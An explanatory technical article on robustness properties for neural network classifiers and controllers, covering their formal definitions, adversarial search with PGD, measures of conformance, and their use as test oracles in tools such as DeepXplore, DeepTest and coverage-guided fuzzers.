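# Using robustness properties as test oracles and training objectives for neural networks

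## What does a robustness property say?

A robustness property is a formal statement that, for every input in a given region, a neural network's output stays the same or stays within a stated limit. The usual example is that an image classifier should give a picture the same label if no pixel changes by more than some small amount. Accurate networks turned out to violate this property badly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a perturbation too slight to change what a person sees can change a network's answer. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for a language in which engineers write such properties, gives the standard illustration, in which a network labels a handwritten 0 as a 5 after a slight alteration that leaves it plainly a 0. An altered input like this, found by searching the permitted region, is called an adversarial example.

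Robustness properties now have two practical uses besides the study of attacks. Software testers use them as test oracles, which are rules for deciding whether a program's output on a test is acceptable. Machine-learning engineers turn them into training objectives, which push a network towards satisfying the property. Both groups start from the same formula, so a poor choice harms both.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

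A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns one score for each class. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the input is 784 numbers between 0 and 1 and the output is ten scores. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, written argmax f(x). Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities and call them the network's "confidence" in each class.

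The network turns its input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies an activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, θ.

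Training looks for parameters θ that make a loss function L(θ, x, y) small. The loss measures how far the network's output on an input x falls short of the correct label y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. A confidence of 0.85 gives a loss of about 0.16, and a confidence of 0.45 gives about 0.80. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope and repeats this over many examples.

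The same calculus works with the parameters fixed and the input free to vary. It gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and anyone can use these slopes to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss. Most attacks in this field use this input gradient.

### Distance and the ε-ball

"Slightly altered" needs a measure of distance. The most common one in this literature is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single coordinate. The Euclidean distance, which adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root, is the main alternative. Given a distance and a radius ε, the ε-ball around an input x₀ is the set of all inputs no farther from it than ε:

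B(x₀; ε) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε }

Under the ℓ∞ distance this "ball" is really a cube, since each pixel may move by up to ε independently. The two distances can differ greatly for the same change. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and a Euclidean distance of 2.8. For images, one must also exclude the parts of the cube where any pixel is below 0 or above 1, because those points are not valid images.

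What a robustness property requires depends mostly on its radius. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. They used a radius of ε = 0.3 for MNIST. At that radius, a simple one-step attack reduced their ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.2% on unaltered digits to 6.4%.

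### The general form, and four versions of it

With a region in hand, a property takes the shape that software engineers have long used for programs, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output:

for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

P defines the region and Q states what must hold there. For robustness around a data point, P(x) is "x lies in the ε-ball around x₀". Q may also refer to the original input x₀, its label, or the network's output on it. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same thing from the attacker's side. The attacker looks for an admissible input that is close enough to the original and changes the network's behaviour by a stated amount. The network is robust at x₀ if no such input exists. They also observe that the field had not agreed on what robustness to attack means, and the disagreement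 is mostly about Q.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) sorts the common choices of robustness property into four definitions. In each, x ranges over the ε-ball around x₀, y is the correct label of x₀, and f_y(x) is the network's confidence in that label.

- Classification robustness, CR(ε): argmax f(x) = y. The correct class keeps the highest score everywhere in the ball.
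- Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η): f_y(x) > η. The confidence in the correct class stays above a threshold η.
- Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ): ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ. The output moves by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L): ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖. The output moves by at most L times as far as the input has moved.

A network cannot be trained directly on classification robustness because the argmax operation has no useful gradient. Strong classification robustness uses a confidence instead, which has a gradient that training can follow. Casadio and colleagues took the definition from DL2, an earlier system for training with logical formulas, and DL2's developers set η to 0.52.

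The definitions also differ in whether they need a label. Classification robustness and strong classification robustness require the correct label of x₀. Standard and Lipschitz robustness compare the network's outputs only with each other, so they work on unlabelled inputs. They also apply to networks that output a quantity, such as a steering command, instead of a class. A common intermediate definition requires only that the network assign x the same class as x₀, whether or not that class is correct.

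A robust network can still be inaccurate. A network that returns the same output for every input satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0 and Lipschitz robustness with L = 0, but it classifies only a tenth of inputs correctly when the inputs are ten equally frequent digits. In practice, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack ended up predicting one fixed class for every input.

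### Which version implies which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. Inside the ball the input has moved by at most ε, so the output has moved by at most L times ε, and LR(ε, L) therefore gives SR(ε, εL). With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the values in the experiments of Casadio and colleagues, the output may move by 1 at the edge of the ball and by only 0.1 a tenth of the way out. (They paired this with standard robustness at δ = 10, so their Lipschitz property was ten times stricter even at the edge.)

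Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, because it allows the output to jump by the full δ however close x lies to x₀, and a steep enough jump violates any fixed L. Casadio and colleagues conclude that some models satisfy standard robustness but do not satisfy Lipschitz robustness for any L. This is true of functions in general, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so some finite L always exists for it, though it may be far too large to be useful. In practice, a ReLU network that satisfies standard robustness can still violate Lipschitz robustness for the L the engineer has chosen. The one-way relation still helps when proofs are hard to get. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), a study of a small flight controller, checks a version of standard robustness and notes that any counterexample to it also refutes the Lipschitz property, while the converse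 need not hold.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness as long as η is at least one half, since only one class can have a confidence above 0.5. This doesn't hold for smaller η. With η = 0.4, for example, an input that gets 0.42 for the correct class and 0.45 for another satisfies the strong property but not the plain one. Classification robustness never guarantees the strong property, because a class can have the highest confidence at only 0.3, with the remaining 0.7 spread across the other nine.

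There is no such order between the two pairs. Casadio and colleagues show this with two images of a 7. The network has 85% confidence that the clear image is a 7 and 51% confidence that the doubtful one is, with 9 as the rival class. The table applies classification robustness and standard robustness to four possible effects of a small perturbation. For standard robustness, it uses an illustrative limit of δ = 0.1 on the change in any class's confidence.

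| Confidence in "7" before | After | Answer after | Classification robustness | Standard robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 7 | holds | holds |
| 85% | 45% | 9 | fails | fails |
| 51% | 91% | 7 | holds | fails |
| 51% | 49% | 9 | fails | holds |

The verdicts agree on the clear image but are opposite on the doubtful one. The conflict is limited to doubtful images because, if no confidence moves by more than δ, the gap between the leading class and the runner-up shrinks by at most 2δ, so a correct answer that leads by more than 2δ cannot change. With δ = 0.1, a lead of more than 20 percentage points is enough. The clear 7 leads by at least 70 points, while the doubtful 7 leads by 2.

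By the same reasoning, a Lipschitz constant can guarantee that the label stays the same. If the top score exceeds every other score by at least m, and each score changes by at most L times the size of the perturbation, then no perturbation smaller than m/(2L) changes the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), which reviews ten years of networks built around such bounds, calls this kind of radius a "certificate", which a program returns with the input's classification.

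Casadio and colleagues argue that classification robustness is wrong about the doubtful image, since it accepts a large change in confidence and rejects a trivial one. They advise against both classification versions where possible, also because these versions can contradict themselves. Suppose a 7 and a 9 in the training data lie less than 2ε apart. Their balls overlap, and an image in the overlap would have to be classified as both a 7 and a 9. Standard robustness cannot produce this contradiction, because a constant network satisfies it everywhere.

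The advice seems too strong as a general rule. If a machine acts only on the label, say by sorting a letter into a bin, the flip from 7 to 9 has consequences but the jump from 51% to 91% has none. Classification robustness is also the easiest to explain, because it has no second parameter. Casadio and colleagues find Lipschitz robustness the most desirable version but also the hardest to interpret, because few people could say what it means for the distance between two lists of probabilities to be at most twice the distance between two pictures. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) reports that most verification work has stayed with classification robustness.

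### Local and global properties

All four definitions are local, meaning that each concerns only the region around one input x₀. Applied to a data set, a definition gives a separate statement for each input, and each statement can hold or fail independently. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first practical programs for proving such statements and tested it on five arbitrary inputs to one aircraft controller, at five radii. For one input, the program found a violation at a radius of 0.05 and proved that none existed at 0.025. For three of the others, it proved robustness at 0.1, the largest radius tried. For one of those three, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

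A global property requires f(x₁) and f(x₂) to be similar for every pair of inputs with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, so it covers the inputs between the balls, which a local result does not. To check it, Katz and colleagues placed two copies of the network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the check must cover the whole input space. They managed it only for small networks.

Classification robustness makes no sense as a global property, because only a network that assigns every image the same class could satisfy it. Any image can be turned into any other in steps shorter than ε, and if the class stays the same at every step, the first and last images must share it. Standard and Lipschitz robustness don't have this problem, because they allow the output to change slightly at each step, and these changes can add up.

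A property can also be global in the sense that an engineer describes its region directly instead of centring it on a data point. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance ρ to the intruder, two angles, the aircraft's own speed v_own and the intruder's speed v_int. It returns a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the lowest score marks the best action.

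Property 2 in the list of Katz and colleagues concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. In such a situation "clear of conflict" need not be the best advisory, but it should never be the worst. In the general form:

P(x): ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, v_own ≥ 1,145 feet per second, v_int ≤ 60 feet per second

Q(f(x)): the score for "clear of conflict" is lower than at least one of the other four scores

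The two angles may take any value, and the missing bounds come from the inputs' ordinary operating range. The region is a box with a different width in each direction, which Flinkow and colleagues call a hyper-rectangle. The ε-cube is the special case with equal widths. The box's edges have physical meaning, unlike those of a cube of pixels. Q also differs from image robustness in that it forbids one bad outcome and otherwise leaves the controller free, which Flinkow and colleagues regard as typical of controllers.

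Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 of the networks. It held on one and failed on the other 35. The failures were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which for all 36 was something other than "clear of conflict". Proving or refuting a precise property doesn't settle whether a network should have to satisfy it.

### The oracle problem, and three uses for one formula

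A statement like this is useful to a tester because generating test inputs for a program is easy to automate, but checking whether the outputs are right often is not. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* defines the test oracle problem as the difficulty of distinguishing correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to inspect every output.

This problem is acute for neural networks. People train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. Labels provide the expected output only for inputs that somebody has labelled. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground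 Truth* (2025) deals with a network for Mars exploration that divides images into regions by content. Space simulators can produce any number of Martian landscapes to test it on, but they do not produce the maps of regions needed to check its output.

A robustness property makes it possible to test a network on inputs whose correct outputs are not known in advance, because it relates outputs to one another. Someone testing a program that squares numbers may not know the square of 13.7, but does know that −13.7 must give the same result. Testers call a required relation between outputs on two or more related inputs a metamorphic relation. Robustness is one such relation. It requires the network to give a seed input with a known label the same label after the input is altered within the permitted region. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes comparing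 predictions before and after an alteration as widely adopted in testing single networks, but cautions that a changed prediction does not count as a definitive error.

Barr and colleagues measure a test oracle against the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle therefore misses faults, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. A robustness oracle can do both. It raises a false alarm if the label changes because the altered image has become unreadable. If it only compares predictions, it also misses the fault when the network gives the seed and all its variants the same wrong label.

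The second use is training, in which an engineer adds a loss term that grows with the size of the violation. This requires translating the property from logic into arithmetic. The third use is proof, in which a program called a verifier tries to show that no input in the region violates the property. Unlike a test, a proof covers infinitely many inputs. Casadio and colleagues connect the uses in a cycle in which, after a failed proof, the engineer retrains the network to satisfy the property and then tries the proof again.

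### Searching for a violation with PGD

Testing, training and measurement all require finding bad inputs inside the region. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The version that Mądry and colleagues popularized works as follows for an image x₀ with label y.

1. Choose a random starting point in the ε-ball around x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the network's parameters fixed.
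3. Move every pixel by a small step α, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball: reset any pixel that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check whether the property fails at the point reached. If it holds, start again from another random point.

Steps 2 to 4 make up a single formula, in which Π stands for the projection and ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the input:

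xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Despite its name, projected gradient descent maximizes the loss here, by descending on its negative. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. A pixel that starts at 0.50 can then range from 0.20 to 0.80. If a step moves it from 0.795 to 0.805, the projection returns it to 0.80. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

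The search method adapts to other properties. For standard robustness, the search tries to increase the distance between f(x) and f(x₀) instead of the loss. The random start is essential here because the distance is zero at x₀ and gives no direction to follow. When the allowed inputs form a box, as in ACAS Xu, the projection clips each input variable to its own bounds.

Any violation that PGD finds can be confirmed by running the network once, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. PGD follows the local gradient of the loss, so it can stop at one maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere in the ball. To see how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based methods would do no better. They granted that isolated, much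 higher maxima might still exist. The result also depends on how many steps and restarts PGD uses. In their tests, the same MNIST network, trained to resist attack, kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from a single start but 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

### Three measures of conformance

A network's robustness can be measured in at least three ways, depending on how hard one looks for violations. The names here follow Casadio and colleagues.

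To compute constraint accuracy, one draws random points from each seed input's region, finds the share at which Q holds, and averages these shares over all seeds. This estimates how often someone would encounter a violation by chance.

Constraint security uses an attack. One runs PGD, or another strong search, once for each seed, and counts the share of seeds for which Q still holds at the point that the attack returns. (The developers of DL2 used the name "constraint accuracy" for this measure, which can confuse readers of both papers.)

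Constraint satisfaction is the share of seeds for which Q holds at every point of the region, which only a verifier can prove.

The gap between the random and the adversarial measure can be very large. Flinkow and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network and measured standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. It labelled 99.30% of the test images correctly and had a constraint accuracy of 85.64%, but its constraint security was 0.49%.

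Geometry explains much of this. If a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of equal size, random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker makes every change push the score in the same direction. The worst case is about 48 times the typical random effect, and the ratio grows with the number of pixels. Casadio and colleagues left constraint accuracy out of their detailed discussion because it was uniformly high, at 98% and above.

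If a property holds everywhere in a region, neither random sampling nor an attack can find a violation there, so constraint satisfaction can never exceed constraint accuracy or constraint security on the same seeds. Either of the latter two can be higher than the other, because a random sample may hit a violation that a gradient search misses.

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate even a simple property is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit, and some cases end with neither a proof nor a counterexample. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) reports these separately as "unknown". For one of its networks, trained on pictures of clothing, random samples satisfied the property 99.9% of the time. An attack built on the same logic as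 the training found no violation for 99.8% of the seeds, but that share fell to 56.2% under an attack built on a different logic. A figure for constraint security is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it. The verifier proved the property for 25.8% of the seeds and reached no verdict on a further 35.0%.

Three measures of correctness correspond to these. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered examples that the network classifies correctly, robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and certified accuracy is the share that it is proven to classify correctly throughout the region. The accuracy measures coincide with the measures of conformance only when the property requires the correct label. For example, a network that classifies an image of a 7 as a 9 throughout the ε-ball satisfies standard robustness at that seed, but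 the seed counts as an error in all three accuracy measures.

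## How does a property decide whether a test has passed?

To use a robustness property as a test oracle, a tester takes a seed input, usually an image with a known label, and alters it in a way the property permits. The tester then runs the network on both versions and compares the outputs. If they differ by more than the property allows, the test has failed. A computer can repeat this procedure thousands of times unattended.

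Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, turn this procedure into a definition. Ideally they would require a network to agree with perfect human perception on every possible input. Since that is impractical, they settle for a substitute. Let X be a finite set of correctly labelled inputs. A new input x′ passes if X contains some x for which

‖x − x′‖ ≤ b and argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

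The bound b serves the same purpose as the radius ε of a robustness property. Sun and colleagues would prefer to use human perception to decide whether two inputs are close enough, and they treat the distance as an approximation. The right bound depends on the problem.

The definition requires only one such x, so it is more lenient than classification robustness. Where the ε-balls of a 7 and a 9 overlap, the requirements of classification robustness conflict, but an image passes this oracle with either label. Read literally, the definition also means that no input far from every labelled one can pass, even if the network's answer is sensible. It is more useful to treat such inputs as having no test result.

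### One image, three tests

Suppose the seed is a handwritten 7 with pixel values between 0 and 1. The network's confidence is 92% for a 7 and 5% for a 1. The tester lets each pixel change by at most 0.1.

In the first test, the tester adds 0.06 to every pixel and caps the values at 1. The largest change is 0.06, which is within the limit. The confidence in 7 falls to 88%, but 7 still has the highest score, so the test passes.

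In the second test, every pixel's value changes by 0.1, up or down, whichever lowers the network's confidence in 7. The image looks grainy but is plainly still a 7. The network now assigns 61% confidence to 1 and 33% to 7. The change is within the limit and the answer is different, so the test fails.

In the third test, the tester fades the horizontal bar of the 7, lowering its pixel values by 0.7, and the network again classifies the image as a 1. This does not count as a failure, because the property covers only changes of up to 0.1. A person might well read the image as a 1 too.

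The limit of 0.1 replaces a human judge here, on the assumption that such small changes never turn a 7 into another digit. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, write this assumption out. Let O(x) be the correct label of x, let T(x, p) be the image that results from altering x with settings p, and let d(p) be a condition on those settings, such as "no pixel changes by more than 0.1". They call d a similarity constraint if, for every x,

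d(p) implies O(T(x, p)) = O(x)

Given such a constraint, a test fails when d(p) holds and the network's class for T(x, p) differs from the label of x. Nobody can fully check the constraint, because that would require O itself. The tester has to choose a condition cautious enough to be believable, and where that condition is wrong, a reported failure may be a false alarm.

In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) point out that an alteration too weak to change anything produces only trivial tests, while one that destroys the image's category produces failures that are not the network's fault.

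### What to compare the answer with

Dunn and colleagues compare the network's new answer with the seed's label, whereas the formula of Sun and colleagues compares it with the network's own answer on the seed. The two comparisons give the same result whenever the network classifies the seed correctly, so many testers discard the seeds it misclassifies. The single-network experiments in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, for example, use only correctly classified images as seeds.

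Comparing a network with itself is a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018), a study of networks that steer cars, gives the general form. In the notation used above, it is

f(T(x)) = S(f(x))

where T alters the input and S states how the output should change in response. Robustness is the special case in which S leaves the output as it was. Other relations ask for a definite change. If someone mirrors a picture of a road from left to right, for instance, the correct steering angle changes sign. No ε-ball could express this, since the mirrored picture is far from the original by any pixel distance.

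A property can also apply to outputs other than labels and numbers. De Silva and colleagues test systems that take a picture as a query and return similar pictures. A test passes if the system returns pictures of the same category for the original query and its altered version.

A differential oracle compares the outputs of several networks. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran networks built for the same task on the same input and recorded a failure whenever the outputs disagreed. If one driving network turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. The method needs no labels, even for the seed inputs.

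Disagreements are easier to find with a directed search. Pei and colleagues began with a seed that all the networks assigned to the same class c. They picked one network j at random and changed the input to increase

Σ f_k,c(x) − λ₁ · f_j,c(x)

where the sum runs over all the other networks k, and f_k,c(x) is network k's confidence in class c. The sum keeps the other networks' confidence in c high, while the last term drives down the confidence of network j. The number λ₁ sets the balance. They applied this to fifteen networks, three for each of five data sets, with 2,000 seeds per run, and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network.

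A differential oracle requires at least two networks, and a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. It also works badly when the networks are too similar. When Pei and colleagues compared two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by a single example, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the sets differed by 10,000 examples, it found one after 257 steps on average. Similar networks are also likely to make the same errors, and the oracle misses any error that all of them make.

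The table shows how the three comparisons can give different verdicts. The seed is an image labelled 7, the altered image is still a 7, and the tester wants to know whether network A passes.

| A on the seed | A on the altered image | Network B on the altered image | A against the label | A against itself | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 | fails | fails | fails |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | fails | passes | fails |
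| 1 | 7 | 7 | passes | fails | passes |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | fails | fails | passes |

Only the comparison with the label is right every time, provided the altered image is still a 7. If the alteration has turned the 7 into a 1, both networks in the last row are correct. The first two comparisons then raise false alarms, and only the differential oracle correctly reports no failure.

### When the output is a quantity

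For a network that outputs a quantity, requiring identical outputs is too strict. A driver can safely follow a given road at slightly different steering angles, so the property needs a tolerance. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had done well in a self-driving competition run by Udacity. Each predicts a steering angle from camera images. The testers blurred, rotated, brightened or otherwise altered the images, or added artificial fog and rain, and set a tolerance based on each network's usual error:

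(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. The tester chooses λ. Every seed needs a label because the human angle is the reference.

Steering angles are scaled from −1 to 1, where 1 is 25 degrees, the sharpest turn in the data. Suppose the human drives straight ahead, and Chauffeur, given a foggy version of the scene, steers 10 degrees to one side. The deviation is 0.4, and its square is 0.16. The limit is λ times Chauffeur's MSE of 0.06, so the test fails with λ = 1, where the limit is 0.06, but passes with λ = 5, where it is 0.30.

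The next table shows the limit for Chauffeur converted to degrees and the total number of failures that Tian and colleagues reported for all three networks. "Simple alterations" are single changes such as blurring or rotation.

| λ | Limit for Chauffeur | Simple alterations | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

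Increasing λ removes both false alarms and real faults from the count of failures, and the totals don't show how many of each. Tian and colleagues inspected the 6,339 failures they reported at λ = 5 and judged 130 to be false alarms, but inspecting failed tests cannot reveal faults among the tests that passed.

A weakness of this rule is that, unlike a fixed tolerance, it gives a less accurate network a wider limit. At λ = 5, Rambo, with an MSE of 0.05, may deviate by up to 12.5 degrees, and Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, by up to 17.7 degrees. An error of 15 degrees therefore counts as a fault in Rambo but is acceptable in Epoch, although the car would leave its lane just as quickly in both cases.

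Tian and colleagues also had to account for alterations that change the correct angle, such as a rotation by 30 degrees. For the simple alterations, they counted failures only where the network's average error on the altered images was close to its average on the originals (within 0.03 for the figures in the table). This filter uses the network's own performance to decide whether an alteration is harmless. If a network steers badly on nearly all images of a certain brightness, its average error rises, the filter excludes those images, and the tester misses a systematic fault.

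They exempted fog and rain from the filter, reasoning that the correct angle stays the same in bad weather. Rambo accounts for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog failures at λ = 5, which looks like the kind of systematic weakness the filter could have hidden.

### Searching for inputs that fail

An oracle decides whether a test has passed, but the tester still needs a way to produce tests that are likely to fail. The method that takes the least computation is to pick a brightness, a rotation or a pattern of noise at random from the permitted range and run the network on the altered input. This finds few failures when the changes to the pixels are small.

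Gradient search is far more effective when the tester has access to the network's parameters. *RobOT* (2021) notes that researchers use attacks such as FGSM and PGD as test generators alongside tools designed for testing. Testers can also constrain the search to make its results more realistic. In one setting, Pei and colleagues used the gradient only to choose whether to brighten or darken the whole picture uniformly. In another, they confined the changes to a small rectangle to simulate something covering part of the lens. Their search found a road scene in which a driving network correctly turned left, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

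Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where it means feeding a program large numbers of semi-random inputs. Most fuzzers for neural networks use coverage, a measure of how much of the network the tests have exercised so far. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers on such methods and describe the usual loop:

1. Put a set of seeds in a queue.
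2. Pick a seed and alter it.
3. Run the network on the result and compute the coverage.
4. Use the change in coverage to choose the next seed and the next alteration.
5. Stop when coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out.

For ordinary programs, coverage is typically the share of lines or branches that the tests execute. This measure is uninformative for a neural network, which executes much the same code for every input. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs executed all the code for each of their networks but strongly activated at most about a third of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test.

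Stricter criteria followed. One divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Sun and colleagues adapted a rule for flight software that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. In their version, two tests cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if the first neuron is active in only one of the tests, every other neuron in its layer keeps its state, and the second neuron switches on or off. Newer criteria measure how unusual the network's internal summary of an input is compared with the training data.

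*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) describes a recent fuzzer of this kind. The fuzzer starts from every test image that the network classifies correctly and applies changes such as brightness, contrast, fog, rain and motion blur. Any altered image that the network misclassifies counts as a failure. There is no strict limit on pixel distance, because fog can change almost every pixel without changing what the picture shows. The verdict therefore depends on the tester's judgement that each kind of change, at each strength, leaves the object recognizable.

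They also found that the share of available seeds that led to a failure varied greatly between fuzzers. It was only 7% with the selection rule of TensorFuzz, an earlier tool, 65% with the rule of DeepHunter, another widely used fuzzer, and 78% with a new rule that spreads the alterations more evenly. A fuzzer that keeps returning to a few seeds can report many failures and still leave most of the test set unexplored.

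### Does coverage predict faults?

Coverage does not show whether an output is correct. A test can pass or fail however many new neurons it activates. Sun and colleagues state that their coverage criteria do not depend on the choice of oracle.

The argument for coverage is that tests that exercise more of a network should uncover more of its errors. Guo and colleagues call this an underlying assumption of the method, and they list the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem in the field. Tian and colleagues looked for a weaker link, between coverage and the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for the Epoch network but only about −0.1 for the other two.

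Pei and colleagues ran a more direct test. They searched for inputs on which digit classifiers disagree, both with and without an extra term in the search objective that rewards activating a new neuron. They ran this comparison three times, with 2,000 seeds each time.

| Run | Disagreements without the coverage term | With it | Neuron coverage without | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
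| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Rewarding coverage reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues still count the result as a success because the failing images were more varied. They reasonably argue that a raw count means little when one fault can produce many near-copies of the same failing image. However, they measured variety by how much the images differed from their seeds, and a larger difference also makes it less certain that an image still shows the same digit.

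Sun and colleagues report that a few tests that revealed no faults reached high neuron coverage, so high coverage doesn't show that the tests were demanding. Their own stricter criterion doesn't measure how fault-prone a network is either. On five digit classifiers, their tests covered between 99.4% and 100% of the neuron pairs, but the share of test pairs that were adversarial examples ranged from 7.1% to 18.9%. They consider a network robust if its coverage is high and its share of adversarial examples is low.

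In the broadest recent comparison, Vekariya and colleagues combined seven coverage criteria with three ways of selecting seeds on four image data sets, for 84 set-ups in all. The criteria reached similar levels of coverage, and retraining on the failures brought similar gains whichever criterion had guided the search, but running times differed widely. The fastest criterion, which needs little more than the average internal summary of each class, took about 128 minutes on average. Plain neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and the criterion that divides each neuron's range into sections took more than two days.

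This gives testers a good reason to choose a criterion that takes little compute. Finding out whether coverage helps at all would require comparing a coverage-guided fuzzer with one that ignores coverage and uses the same amount of compute. On the present evidence, coverage can make a search more varied, but a high coverage score is not a reason to trust the network.

### Tests from generative models

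Limiting pixel changes makes the oracle believable but also restricts which faults it can expose. A small ε-ball contains no image in which the object has moved, turned or changed colour. Dunn and colleagues therefore used an image generator, a network that turns random numbers and a requested class into a picture. Since they had requested the class, they knew the label of every new seed. They then altered the values inside the generator's early layers, which control features such as shape and position, and limited the total size of these changes. To test the method, they planted faults in classifiers, like telling castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. Their tests exposed the planted faults, which existing methods failed to do.

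*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* describes LATTE, a 2026 method that also works on an internal representation but starts from real images. One network compresses the seed image into a short code, and another can rebuild an image from any such code. LATTE picks an image of a different class, moves the seed's code part of the way towards that image's code, and rebuilds an image from the result. The developers divided the line between the two codes into ten steps and stopped at the fifth, because beyond it the results came to resemble the other image.

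The evaluation of LATTE used ten classifiers, five data sets and two kinds of oracle. In the single-network tests, each method altered 100 correctly classified seeds, and a changed prediction counted as a failure. On one digit classifier, LATTE produced 2,982 failures, compared with 2,451 for Mimicry and 322 for SINVAD, two earlier generators. In the differential tests, each method generated 10,000 images, and a disagreement between two networks counted as a failure. On pictures of clothing, LATTE caused 4,726 disagreements, compared with 2,696 for the competing method CIT4DNN and 676 for SINVAD. All these failure counts are averages over ten runs.

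It is hard to say how many of these failures are faults, because an 8 that has moved halfway towards a 9 may look like a 9. The developers used a separate image-recognition network to measure how much each test differed from its seed, and LATTE's tests differed least. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that the seeds' labels still apply to them.

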